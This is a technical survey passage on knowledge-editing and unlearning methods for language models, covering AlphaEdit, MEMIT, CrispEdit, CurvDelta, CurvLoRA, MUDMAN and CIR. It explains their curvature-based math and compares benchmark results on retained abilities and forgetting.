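AlphaEdit's performance also depends on the model's architecture. Suresh and Hariharan found that it worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but reached only 45% efficacy on Gemma2-2B. Gemma2 rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the hidden state, which breaks the assumption that a change in W produces a proportional change in the hidden state.

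### Editing tests and free generation

A model can pass the usual editing tests after losing its general abilities. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) applied 1,000 edits to a Qwen model with AlphaEdit's published settings. The edited model scored 27.5% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but edit success was 100% and its answers about neighbouring facts looked normal. The same model edited with MEMIT scored 60.5% on MMLU.

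Many editing tests also use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer when it predicts each new one. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that a wrong prediction therefore doesn't affect later ones. In free generation, the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured the difference using questions that models had answered wrongly before editing. After single MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B, the success rate was 96.7% on the usual test and 64.9% when the model wrote its own answer. A large part of the problem was that edited models often gave the right answer and then continued, repeating it or adding something false. In a separate comparison, a judge model accepted 88.6% of the answers when the evaluator cut them to the correct length,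 and 46.1% when they ran until the edited model stopped generating. After 1,000 edits in sequence, MEMIT's success rate on Llama-3-8B was zero, even with teacher forcing.

That study did not include AlphaEdit, and AlphaEdit's effect on free generation is unclear. Fang and colleagues reported fluent text from LLaMA3 after 2,000 edits, with a consistency score (agreement between generated and reference text) of 32.4. Suresh and Hariharan ran the published code and got incoherent text and a score of 3.4. The unedited model scored only 3.6 in their run, compared with 24.1 in the original paper, which points to a fault in the code. Replacing the text-generation function improved the unedited model's score, but the edited models' text was still incoherent, and Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the code or the edits were responsible.

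### Why the output half of K-FAC drops out

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, connect these editors to K-FAC, which uses two matrices for each layer. The input matrix A is the average of kkᵀ, and the output matrix G is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs. The quadratic damage from an update ΔW is then proportional to trace(G ΔW A ΔWᵀ). MEMIT's C is an estimate of A, up to the factor λ, but neither MEMIT nor AlphaEdit includes G in its formula.

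Leaving out G might seem to waste half of the curvature information. Kwon and colleagues prove that it makes no difference when the update has to produce the new values exactly, meaning ΔW K = R. The update with the least damage is then

ΔW* = R(KᵀA⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀA⁻¹,

whatever G is. To see why, write any other update that satisfies the constraint as ΔW* + E. Since both produce R, EK must be zero. When the damage is expanded, the cross term contains ΔW*AEᵀ = R(KᵀA⁻¹K)⁻¹(EK)ᵀ, which is therefore zero as well. The only remaining addition is trace(G E A Eᵀ), which is never negative, so no choice of E can reduce the damage. In plain terms, the constraint already fixes how every output must change for the new keys. An editor can only choose how to spread that change over the inputs, and the best spread depends on A alone.

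The proposition applies directly to methods that insert facts exactly. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME as one of these methods and MEMIT as a relaxed version that only approximates the new values. In a relaxed version, G could matter if the penalty included it, because the editor could then apply less of the change to sensitive outputs. The objectives of MEMIT and AlphaEdit omit G, so it does not affect their updates. The proposition also takes the new values R as given, so it does not rule out using G to choose better ones.

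### The choice of preservation text

C is these editors' only source of information about the abilities to be kept, so what they protect depends on the text used to compute it. If that text contains little code or mathematics, C is small along the input directions that those skills use, and the editor can change the weights along those directions with little restriction.

Kwon and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, whose training data are public, by making 2,000 edits with MEMIT in one batch. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems.

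| Text used for C | Edit efficacy (%) | GSM8K (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | – | 77.3 | 39.0 |
| Wikipedia | 83.0 | 35.2 | 14.0 |
| Another Wikipedia sample | 78.9 | 37.8 | 23.2 |
| Pretraining mix | 78.7 | 48.5 | 23.8 |
| The model's own text | 76.7 | 48.3 | 26.8 |

The pretraining mix protected mathematics much better than either Wikipedia sample did. The evidence for code is weaker, because the second Wikipedia sample did almost as well as the full mix. With so few problems, a difference of several points can arise by chance.

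The last row is Moir, Kwon and colleagues' method. It starts from a random token, lets the model continue for up to 256 tokens, and repeats this 100,000 times, which takes about two hours. Starting from the standard beginning-of-text marker works less well, because over half of the texts then open like a chatbot's reply. A random first token produces a broader mix of code, mathematics and prose. Moir does not need training data, which most developers of open models do not publish. Kwon and colleagues attribute its good results to instruction tuning, which changes a model's behavior in ways that the pretraining text does not reflect.

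The largest differences were on Qwen3-8B, which scored 73.0% on MMLU and 88.2% on GSM8K before editing. Each cell below gives the percentage with Wikipedia and then with Moir.

| Method and number of edits | Edit efficacy | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, 5,000 in one batch | 76.7 / 71.8 | 56.0 / 60.9 | 31.9 / 68.9 |
| MEMIT, 5,000 in sequence | 94.3 / 91.2 | 65.3 / 70.8 | 74.1 / 86.3 |
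| AlphaEdit, 5,000 in one batch | 80.9 / 72.8 | 53.4 / 65.3 | 12.4 / 74.6 |
| AlphaEdit, 10,000 in one batch | 62.0 / 47.4 | 48.9 / 66.1 | 2.6 / 75.9 |
| AlphaEdit, 5,000 in sequence | 81.4 / 85.3 | 40.2 / 60.9 | 0.2 / 56.5 |

After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits in one batch, GSM8K accuracy was 10.9% with Wikipedia and 79.9% with Moir. Some of the gain in the batch experiments may come from weaker editing, since fewer of the new facts were inserted with Moir. Weaker editing cannot explain the AlphaEdit result for sequential edits, where Moir gave higher efficacy and much higher mathematics accuracy. But Moir protected neighbouring facts less well in that experiment, with a specificity of 36.9% compared with 57.3% for Wikipedia. Text that covers more skills seems to give less protection to the encyclopedic facts that Wikipedia represents best.

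The text mattered much less for AlphaEdit on the other two models. After 5,000 edits in sequence, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 66.4% on GSM8K with Wikipedia and 68.9% with Moir, and OLMo-2 scored 73.9% and 75.6%. With Wikipedia, Llama also had an edit efficacy of 82.9%, although Liu and colleagues found that AlphaEdit had ruined the closely related LLaMA3-8B after the same number of edits. Kwon and colleagues chose the eigenvalue cutoff separately for each model, which may explain the difference. A lower cutoff protects more directions but leaves fewer for new facts. After 20,000 edits in one batch with Wikipedia, both models kept nearly all of their general abilities, but efficacy was only 38.6% on Llama and 24.9% on OLMo-2.

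## CrispEdit and CurvDelta: confining updates to low-curvature directions

MEMIT and AlphaEdit measure a weight change by its effect on one layer's outputs. Those outputs can change a lot without altering the model's answers if later layers barely use the change. CrispEdit (February 2026) and CurvDelta (November 2026) instead estimate the effect on the answers. Both restrict updates to low-curvature directions, which are combinations of weight changes that barely alter the model's answers on the preservation data.

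### Measuring damage before training has converged

CrispEdit minimises the edit loss while keeping damage to other capabilities below a tolerance ε. Ikram and colleagues measure this damage with a Bregman divergence, so the quadratic formula applies even if training has not converged. Let z be the model's logits for an input, z₀ the original model's logits and ℓ the loss as a function of the logits. The divergence is

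D(z, z₀) = ℓ(z) − ℓ(z₀) − ∇ℓ(z₀)ᵀ(z − z₀).

The gradient of D is Jᵀ(∇ℓ(z) − ∇ℓ(z₀)), where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. This gradient is zero at the original weights, so the damage from a small update d is ½dᵀGd, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, the average of JᵀH_zJ.

With the usual language-model loss, D is the KL divergence from the original model, which does not depend on the recorded token. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the original model gives the recorded one a probability of 0.8. If an edit lowers this to 0.7, the loss rises by 0.134 but the divergence is only 0.026. If an edit raises it to 0.9, the loss falls by 0.118 and the divergence is 0.044. Limiting the divergence therefore does not limit the rise in loss on a particular text. The two measures agree on average only if the recorded tokens occur as often as the original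 model predicts.

### How K-FAC approximates curvature

CrispEdit and CurvDelta both approximate G with K-FAC, which *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced to speed up training.

Consider a layer that turns an input a into an output Wa, and let g be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to that output. The gradient with respect to W is then gaᵀ. For one token, the curvature entry linking weights W_ij and W_kl is the product of gᵢgₖ and aⱼaₗ. The exact matrix averages these products over all tokens. K-FAC averages the two parts separately and then multiplies them:

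G ≈ A ⊗ S, where A is the average of aaᵀ and S is the average of ggᵀ.

The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of A by every entry of S. CrispEdit edits 4,096 × 14,336 weight matrices in LLaMA-3-8B. The exact curvature matrix for one of them has about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ entries, while A and S together have 222 million.

Averaging inputs and gradients separately loses the information about which ones occur together. Suppose half the tokens have a = (1, 0) and g = (1, 0), and the other half have a = (0, 1) and g = (0, 1). Only the two diagonal weights of W affect the answers, and each has an exact curvature of 0.5. K-FAC gives all four weights a curvature of 0.25, so it underestimates the curvature of the two weights that matter and protects two that have no effect. In the form that CrispEdit and CurvDelta use, K-FAC also ignores interactions between layers.

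### Rotating, masking and rotating back

The eigenvectors of A are combinations of the layer's inputs, and those of S are combinations of its outputs. Pairing an output eigenvector uᵢ with an input eigenvector vⱼ gives a direction for changing the whole weight matrix, uᵢvⱼᵀ. Its curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues. CrispEdit uses these directions as follows:

1. Compute A and S on the preservation data for each edited layer, and find their eigenvectors U_in and U_out.
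2. Rank the directions by curvature and block the smallest group that accounts for a fraction γ of the total.
3. Compute the gradient Q of the edit loss and rotate it into the eigenvector basis, giving U_outᵀQU_in.
4. Set the entries for blocked directions to zero and rotate the result back.
5. Update the weights with this projected gradient, and repeat steps 3 to 5 for the next batch of edits.

If M is a matrix with 0 for each blocked direction and 1 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry, steps 3 and 4 give

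Q_projected = U_out((U_outᵀQU_in) ⊙ M)U_inᵀ.

A higher γ blocks more directions. This procedure never builds the full projection matrix, and a developer can reuse the eigenvectors and M for later edits.

Kwon and colleagues' proof that the output half of K-FAC drops out assumes that the layer's new outputs are fixed in advance. The proof does not apply to CrispEdit, which only has to make the new answer more probable and can therefore use S to avoid output changes that would disturb other answers.

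### Why AlphaEdit allows fewer directions

In its ideal form, AlphaEdit requires ΔW a = 0 for every input a in the preservation data. Ikram and colleagues prove that any such update has zero curvature, so every direction AlphaEdit allows is in the set that CrispEdit is designed to use. If ΔW a = 0, the layer's output does not change, so the model's logits do not change either. Multiplying the derivatives J for that example by the update therefore gives zero. Since G is an average of JᵀH_zJ over the examples, multiplying G by the update also gives zero.

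The reverse is not true, because AlphaEdit rules out some updates that have zero curvature. Suppose later layers use only the sum of two outputs. An update that raises one output and lowers the other by the same amount leaves every answer unchanged, so it has zero curvature, but AlphaEdit still rules it out because the individual outputs change.

This proof applies to directions with exactly zero curvature, but both methods use cutoffs in practice, so AlphaEdit can allow some directions that CrispEdit does not. AlphaEdit allows input directions with eigenvalues below 0.01, whatever the output. If an input eigenvalue of 0.005 is paired with an output eigenvalue of 1,000, the curvature is their product, 5, which CrispEdit might block.

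### A test with exact curvature

Ikram and colleagues first tested the idea on LeNet-5, an image classifier small enough to compute its exact Hessian. They trained it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, until it reached 99% accuracy. They then trained it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, using projected gradients to preserve its accuracy on digits. They recomputed the projection whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%.

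Projecting with the exact Hessian let the network learn the clothing images while keeping its accuracy on digits. The Gauss-Newton matrix gave a similar trade-off, and K-FAC came reasonably close. Adam-NSCL, an earlier method that uses only the covariance of each layer's inputs, did worse. These results support using output information as well as inputs. They are weaker evidence for CrispEdit's standard version for language models, which does not recompute the projection as the weights change.

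### Thousands of edits under free generation

For the main tests, Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 edits to five layers of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, estimating curvature on 10,000 Wikipedia samples. The edited model generated its own answers, and a judge model graded them. In one version, the evaluators used a short template to prompt the model to answer the question, and stopped generation at the first full stop or line break. In the other, they gave the model only the question. The table shows results for the ZsRE questions.

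| Method | Correct with template (%) | Correct with question alone (%) | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 73.5 | – |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9 h 27 min |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 45.5 | 7 h 19 min |
| Fine-tuning, no projection | 46.8 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 5 min |
| Fine-tuning one chosen layer | 69.5 | 25.2 | 69.5 | 70.1 | 75.5 | 22 min |
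| CrispEdit, batch | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 76.0 | 4 min |
| CrispEdit, sequential | 71.1 | 72.8 | 67.8 | 70.2 | 74.0 | 44 min |

The projection improved the edits as well as retention. With teacher forcing, CrispEdit and fine-tuning without projection both gave the new answer 99.1% of the time. But in free generation, the model fine-tuned without projection often failed to stop. For example, after being edited to answer "endangered species", it kept repeating the phrase.

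CrispEdit did not produce the best edits in every test. On recent facts from WikiBigEdit, it answered 28.4% of questions correctly without the template, compared with 73.9% for AlphaEdit. But AlphaEdit's GSM8K score fell to 58.0 in that test, while CrispEdit's was 74.0. With cached curvature, CrispEdit took 3 to 6.5 minutes to make 3,000 edits, depending on the dataset.

Ikram and colleagues report an average capability loss below 1% on LLaMA-3. Across five general tests, the average score changed by −0.4 points after the ZsRE edits, −0.8 after CounterFact and −0.1 after WikiBigEdit. However, the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell by 3 to 4 points in all three cases. Each test used only 200 questions, so chance alone could explain a change of that size in a single result.

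The loss was much larger on Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The average fell by 6.7 points after the ZsRE edits and by about 4 after each of the other two sets. After the ZsRE edits, the IFEval score dropped from 48.3 to 32.8. Fine-tuning one layer lowered the average by only 3.4 points, but 71.4% of answers were correct, compared with 77.8% for CrispEdit. A smaller model may have fewer low-curvature directions available for edits, but Ikram and colleagues also edited different layers, which could explain the larger loss too.

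### How much data and how strict a threshold

CrispEdit needs little preservation data. With 10 samples, LLaMA-3's GSM8K score after the ZsRE edits was 57.5, not far above the 50.0 without projection. With 50 samples it was 74.0, and more data made little difference to the score. Edit success peaked at 78.4% with 500 samples and fell to 69.9% with 100,000.

These results are sensitive to the threshold γ. On ZsRE, γ = 0.5 preserved general abilities well, but on CounterFact the same value gave a GSM8K score of 43.5 and only 45.5% of edits were correct. Increasing γ to 0.9 on CounterFact raised these figures to 76.5 and 79.4%. At 0.99, the GSM8K score stayed the same but edit success fell to 51.6%, because the projection left too little room for new facts. Ikram and colleagues used 0.7 for ZsRE and 0.9 for the other two datasets.

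In sequential editing, later edits must also preserve earlier ones. CrispEdit computes A and S for each group of 100 edits and adds them to running averages, so the projection avoids directions that matter to either the preservation data or past edits without the need to store those edits. This version is sensitive to which tokens are used for the curvature. Success was 71.1% when Ikram and colleagues used the whole question and answer, but 12% in a run with groups of 500 that used only the answer. They suspect this happens because K-FAC treats tokens as independent.

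CrispEdit also withstood more edits than AlphaEdit. After 10,000 ZsRE edits in one batch, the model edited with CrispEdit answered 77.4% of questions correctly with the template and kept a GSM8K score of 71.0. With AlphaEdit, accuracy fell to 0.3% and the GSM8K score to zero. Without the template, however, CrispEdit's success rate fell from 57.4% after 3,000 edits to 31.1% after 10,000.

### How Adam undoes a projection

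CrispEdit projects each gradient and then passes it to the Adam optimizer. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, which can turn the step away from the safe direction. For example, if the safe direction for two weights is (3, 1) and the projected gradient is also (3, 1) at every step, Adam divides the first entry by 3 and the second by 1, so the step becomes (1, 1). A fifth of this step's squared length is outside the safe direction. If the curvature is 100 in the unsafe direction and zero in the safe one, the step causes damage of 20 instead of zero.

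The leakage comes from Adam's uneven scaling. For a similar projection, *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) gives an upper bound on the leakage that shrinks as Adam's scaling factors become more equal and is zero when they are identical.

Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, measured the problem by training Qwen2.5-0.5B to complete eight simple sentences, such as "The capital of France is", while protecting 99% of the singular directions in each weight matrix. These are the pairs of input and output directions along which the matrix has its largest effect. They are computed from the matrix itself, so the method needs no preservation data. Every version learned the eight sentences almost perfectly, but the damage to the model's predictions on other text depended heavily on where the projection was applied.

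| What the projection acts on | Increase in loss on other text | Weight change in protected directions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.0 | 98% |
| The gradient, before Adam | 0.72 | 69% |
| The gradient and the resulting update | 3.28 | 0% |
| The update only, after Adam | 0.13 | 0% |

Projecting twice prevented leakage but caused more damage than projecting only the gradient. This is probably because Adam divides by the size of the gradients it receives, so if a projection removes most of a gradient, Adam enlarges what remains. When Adam receives the full gradient and the projection comes afterwards, the remaining step stays small.

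### Building the restriction into the update

CurvDelta prevents leakage by changing what training adjusts. Xiao and colleagues freeze the original weights and write the update to each matrix as

ΔW = P_out δ P_in,

where δ is a trainable matrix that starts at zero. P_out and P_in remove the high-curvature output and input directions. The optimizer can change δ in any way, and ΔW will still be in the allowed space. With ordinary gradient descent, this is equivalent to projecting the gradient. With Adam, the two differ.

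This design projects twice, which is a potential weakness. The gradient passes through P_out and P_in before it reaches δ, and the projections are applied again when δ becomes ΔW. Chavan and colleagues make this criticism of OPLoRA, an adapter method that has the same structure but protects singular directions, and it applies equally to CurvDelta.

Xiao and colleagues nevertheless found a small advantage over projecting the gradient alone. They used SimNPO to remove a tenth of the TOFU authors from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with the same projections in both versions. At the higher of two learning rates, building in the restriction improved forget quality from −0.68 to −0.19 and utility from 65.1 to 65.6. At the lower rate, forget quality improved from −1.70 to −1.11 and utility from 66.1 to 66.3. These results may be more relevant to unlearning than a test with eight training sentences, but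 the differences in utility are small. Xiao and colleagues did not compare CurvDelta with projecting only after Adam, which caused the least damage in Chavan and colleagues' test.

### Two ways to choose the safe directions

CrispEdit ranks directions by their combined curvature, while CurvDelta cuts the largest eigenvalues from each factor separately. Suppose a layer has output eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1 and input eigenvalues of 5 and 0.01. The four directions have these curvatures:

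| | Input eigenvalue 5 | Input eigenvalue 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Output eigenvalue 10 | 50 | 0.1 |
| Output eigenvalue 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |

A product threshold of 0.2 keeps the directions with curvatures of 0.1 and 0.001. CurvDelta cuts the top eigenvalue from each factor, which keeps only the 0.001 direction. It removes the 0.1 direction because the output eigenvalue is large, even though the small input eigenvalue makes the combination fairly safe.

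The same γ also has different effects in the two methods. With γ = 0.9, CrispEdit blocks directions that account for at least 90% of the total curvature, leaving up to 10%. CurvDelta leaves up to 10% of each factor, so at most 1% of the total. In the example, the direction with a curvature of 50 accounts for 98.8% of the total, so CrispEdit would block only that direction and keep the other three. CurvDelta would still keep only one.

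CurvDelta allows updates in fewer directions than CrispEdit but needs less computation. It stores only the leading eigenvectors of each factor, whereas CrispEdit stores all of them and the mask M. On TOFU with the 3-billion-parameter model, training took 1,004 seconds with CurvDelta and 2,482 with CrispEdit, including the time to estimate curvature, compared with 537 for ordinary fine-tuning. CurvDelta's peak memory was 38.4 GB, slightly below CrispEdit's 40.8 GB.

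Separate cuts also allow a low-rank version, CurvLoRA, which replaces δ with a LoRA adapter BA, so the update becomes (P_out B)(A P_in). Here A is one of the adapter's two thin matrices, not the K-FAC input matrix. The projections act directly on the thin matrices, which preserves the low rank and avoids building a full-sized δ. CrispEdit's mask generally cannot preserve the low rank, because removing individual entries can increase it. CurvLoRA's peak memory was 24.4 GB, compared with 17.9 GB for ordinary LoRA.

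### What the preservation bound guarantees

Let κ be the highest curvature left in a layer after the cuts, which is the product of the largest remaining output and input eigenvalues. No allowed update can cause more quadratic damage per unit of squared length than ½κ. Adding up the layers gives

estimated damage ≤ ½ Σ κ‖ΔW‖²,

where ‖ΔW‖² is the sum of the squared weight changes in a layer. In the example, κ is 0.001, so an allowed update of length 1 causes estimated damage of at most 0.0005. An unrestricted update of the same length could cause 25. The update satisfies the tolerance ε whenever Σκ‖ΔW‖² is at most 2ε. CurvDelta does not enforce this condition during training, because it restricts the direction of the update but not its length.

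The guarantee holds only if the update is small enough for the quadratic approximation to be valid, the layers contribute to the damage independently, and K-FAC describes each layer accurately. The preservation data must also represent the abilities the developer wants to keep.

These assumptions failed in practice. Xiao and colleagues tested CurvLoRA on TOFU with three learning rates and three thresholds, and compared the bound with the measured KL divergence on the retain set. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and γ = 0.9, the bound was 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ and the measured divergence was 0.013, about a million times larger. Even in the closest of the nine settings, the measured divergence was 2,400 times the bound.

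The gap was widest at the lowest learning rate, so large updates cannot be the only cause. Another possible cause is selection, because a rule that keeps the directions with the lowest estimated curvature will also tend to keep those whose curvature K-FAC underestimates. The bound is still useful for comparing settings, but it cannot guarantee that an update is safe.

### Results for unlearning

The next table compares the methods using SimNPO. The TOFU columns show results for removing a tenth of the authors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the MUSE columns show results for removing books from Llama-2-7B. In every column, values closer to the retrained model's are better.

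| Method | TOFU forget quality | TOFU forgotten-answer probability (%) | TOFU utility | MUSE verbatim recall | MUSE forgotten knowledge | MUSE retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0 | 10.6 | 64.6 | 14.2 | 29.5 | 68.6 |
| Original model | −26.8 | 99.2 | 62.7 | 99.7 | 46.6 | 69.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | −1.4 | 14.4 | 38.9 | 23.3 | 27.6 | 46.8 |
| CrispEdit | −1.9 | 16.9 | 42.0 | 14.3 | 29.2 | 53.8 |
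| LoRA | −13.5 | 18.2 | 64.6 | 31.6 | 31.1 | 53.4 |
| VILA | −8.4 | 17.7 | 66.8 | 29.8 | 34.8 | 59.0 |
| OPLoRA | −15.5 | 27.4 | 62.9 | 18.5 | 29.3 | 58.2 |
| CurvLoRA | −3.7 | 3.4 | 62.5 | 20.0 | 31.2 | 57.6 |
| CurvDelta | −1.1 | 6.5 | 63.2 | 11.6 | 32.1 | 55.8 |

On TOFU, CurvDelta matched full fine-tuning on forgetting while keeping utility close to that of the retrained model. On real books, it removed verbatim recall, but its score for retained knowledge was almost 13 points below the retrained model's and also below those of VILA, OPLoRA and CurvLoRA.

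Restricting updates to low-curvature directions does not make up for a poor forgetting objective. When Xiao and colleagues used gradient difference on the same TOFU task, full fine-tuning reduced utility to zero, while CurvDelta kept it at 65.5. But CurvDelta's forget quality was −228.7, far worse than the original model's −26.8. The CurvDelta model gave the forgotten answers a probability close to zero, much lower than a model retrained without them would.

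Xiao and colleagues tested whether the choice of directions mattered by comparing low-curvature directions with equal numbers of high-curvature and random ones on the 3-billion-weight model. At the largest learning rate, the model lost utility with either alternative and still forgot less than with low-curvature directions. CurvDelta's benefit on TOFU therefore comes partly from the curvature estimates, not only from restricting updates to fewer directions.

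Restricting the rank can also preserve the model's behaviour. On the same model, the KL divergence on the retain set was 0.62 for full fine-tuning, 0.15 for CurvDelta, 0.04 for ordinary LoRA and 0.01 for CurvLoRA. Ordinary LoRA diverged less than CurvDelta but also forgot much less, with a forget quality of −10.9 compared with CurvDelta's −0.6. CrispEdit's divergence was 0.75, higher than full fine-tuning's. Leakage through Adam may have contributed to this.

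### Learning mathematics and programming

Xiao and colleagues also used CurvDelta to teach Llama-2-7B new skills, training it on either 100,000 mathematics examples or 104,000 programming examples. They measured retention as the average score on three general-knowledge tests. Replay mixes preservation samples into the training data.

| Method | Mathematics (%) | Retention after mathematics (%) | Programming (%) | Retention after programming (%) |
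|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0 | 45.6 | 15.9 | 45.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 36.0 | 31.7 | 38.5 | 40.4 |
| Replay | 36.6 | 42.5 | 40.3 | 40.8 |
| CrispEdit | 36.0 | 36.9 | 39.3 | 40.3 |
| LoRA | 34.2 | 32.3 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| OPLoRA | 34.9 | 42.3 | 37.6 | 43.5 |
| CurvLoRA | 33.3 | 44.7 | 38.9 | 43.5 |
| CurvDelta | 34.7 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 44.4 |

CurvDelta had the best scores in both programming columns, but replay learned more and retained slightly more in mathematics. Replay was much less reliable on the smaller Gemma-3-1B, where retention after mathematics training fell from 24.2% to 14.4% with replay and to 22.9% with CurvDelta. The comparison with CrispEdit may be uneven, because Xiao and colleagues do not list it among the methods whose learning rates they tuned for these tasks.

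Chavan and colleagues' own method, Subspace Tuning, projects the update after Adam computes it, using the singular directions of the weights instead of curvature. After five epochs of training on science questions, Qwen3-8B's average on five general tests fell from 81.0 to 47.1 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 80.1 with Subspace Tuning. Subspace Tuning also scored higher on the science task, at 85.4% compared with 76.1%. Protection was weaker on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost 5.6 points on a different set of general tests after learning to use software tools. These results suggest that a developer without representative preservation data can still protect many abilities, but Chavan and colleagues did not test the method on unlearning.

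## MUDMAN, CIR and RepSelect: filtering each update against retained knowledge

CrispEdit and CurvDelta choose the safe directions from curvature, usually before training starts. Filip Sondej and colleagues have developed three unlearning methods that instead filter updates using the gradients and activations computed during unlearning. Most unlearning methods train on a retain set to repair the damage they cause. Sondej and colleagues argue that methods should avoid causing this damage, because repairing it takes a lot of computation and leaves some of it in place.

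### Hundreds of small experiments

*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective* (Sondej, Yang and Windys, 2025) reports on eight months of small-scale tests. Nearly every technique raised the loss on the forget set, but further training usually restored the knowledge almost immediately. The most successful techniques limited updates to avoid harming other knowledge.

Unlearning can make an answer less likely in many ways, some of which damage other knowledge. A model could stop completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris" by losing the fact itself or by losing the meaning of "capital". In tests, unlearning this fact weakened the completion "Rome" for Italy about 75% as much as it weakened "Paris".

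In one group of experiments, deleting neurons that were active on the forget set and inactive on the retain set worked poorly. Deleting individual weights, scored by the product of the activations before and after each one, worked far better. Ordinary gradient training was still better at finding what to change. This importance score does not use gradients, so the result is weak evidence about Fisher scores, which do.

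### Disruption masking on two weights

MUDMAN (meta-unlearning with disruption masking and normalization) combines the techniques that worked best. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. Compute the retain gradient, add it to a running average r, and take a small training step to lower the retain loss.
2. Train a copy of the model, called the adversary, on a batch from the forget set.
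3. Compute the unlearning gradient u on the adversary and divide it by its overall length.
4. Set uᵢ to zero for every weight where uᵢ and rᵢ have different signs.
5. Apply what remains of the update to the original model.

Every few rounds, a fresh copy of the model replaces the adversary. Step 1 means that MUDMAN still does some repair work.

Step 4 is disruption masking. Suppose weights A and B both have an unlearning gradient of 1, and their retain gradients are 5 and −0.1, respectively. Training subtracts the gradient, so unlearning would lower both weights. Lowering A also lowers the retain loss, so the mask keeps that update. Lowering B would raise the retain loss slightly, so the mask blocks that update.

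An importance score would lead to the opposite choice. If every retain example gives the same gradients, the squared gradients are 25 for A and 0.01 for B, so an importance penalty would penalize changes to A 2,500 times as heavily as changes to B. Squaring removes the sign, so the score is the same whether a change is harmful or helpful.

The sign is a reliable guide only for small steps. If A has a curvature of 25, lowering it reduces the retain loss at first, but lowering it by more than 0.4 raises the loss above its starting value. The sign also doesn't reflect the gradient's size, so a retain gradient of −0.1 blocks a weight's update just as one of −100 does. In a well-trained model, many average gradients are close to zero, and their signs may depend on which examples are in the retain sample. The running average reduces this noise.

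Sondej and colleagues also tried a mask based on the sum of absolute retain gradients, which they compare to an online version of elastic weight consolidation. This sum protects a weight whose movement helps on some texts and harms on others, effects that can cancel in an ordinary average. But it also counts helpful changes as damage. Giving the helpful changes less influence worked much better, and disruption masking worked better still. This comparison favours signed gradients over importance scores, although the model had only 14 million weights and was being trained to forget how to write Python code.

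### What the other parts of MUDMAN contribute

Meta-learning here means computing the unlearning gradient on the adversary, which has just been trained on the unwanted skill. Sondej and colleagues suggest that ordinary unlearning switches off the parts of the network that hold the knowledge but does not erase them. Gradients would then no longer reach those parts, so unlearning would stall. Training the adversary would switch them back on. Sondej and colleagues did not test this hypothesis directly.

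The normalization in step 3 keeps unlearning from slowing down as its gradients shrink. In a test on the 14-million-weight model, the forget loss after relearning was 8.5 with normalization and 4.8 without it.

The main experiments used three models with up to about a billion weights and changed only one matrix in each feed-forward layer. The unlearning target was either Python or molecular biology. An automated search tuned each method and rejected any run that raised the retain loss by more than 0.05. After relearning, MUDMAN had a higher forget loss than TAR, an earlier meta-learning method, in every test. Sondej and colleagues report an overall improvement of 40%, though they simplified TAR by leaving out its initial step.

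Removing the parts of MUDMAN one at a time showed that disruption masking accounted for most of the method's advantage over TAR. Meta-learning and normalization usually helped, but not for every combination of model and task. Meta-learning did not help when the goal was to unlearn a tendency to give cruel answers.

The relearning phase had a fixed length, so these tests measured how slowly the knowledge returned and could not show that it was gone. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions also fell only modestly. Replying to comments on *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, Sondej called the fall "underwhelming". He said it was small mainly because the method was still not selective enough, and partly because the forget texts overlapped little with the questions.

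### Damage in rows and columns

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, explain why masking individual weights does not prevent all damage to retained knowledge. As in the derivation of K-FAC, one token's gradient for weight W_ij is gᵢaⱼ, the product of an output gradient and an input. An update made when input j is active therefore changes all of column j, and if many other texts also activate that input, the update can degrade the model's performance on any of them.

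Suppose a layer has two inputs, one active in every sentence about capitals and the other only in sentences about France. Each input has its own column of weights, and unlearning the capital of France changes both columns. In the capitals column, the change to the top weight harms knowledge about Italy and the change to the bottom weight helps it, while the reverse is true for Spain. A mask based on Italy blocks the change to the top weight but allows the change to the bottom one, which harms knowledge about Spain. Blocking the whole capitals column protects knowledge about both countries and still lets the France column change.

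Sondej and Yang ran a similar test on a real weight matrix. They used the Italian fact to build the mask, the Spanish fact to measure disruption, and a paraphrase of the French fact to measure how well unlearning transferred. Masking whole rows and columns instead of single weights cut the ratio of disruption to transfer from 33% to 5%. The test covered one matrix and one set of facts, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but the cause is general because every gradient of this kind is a sum of such products.

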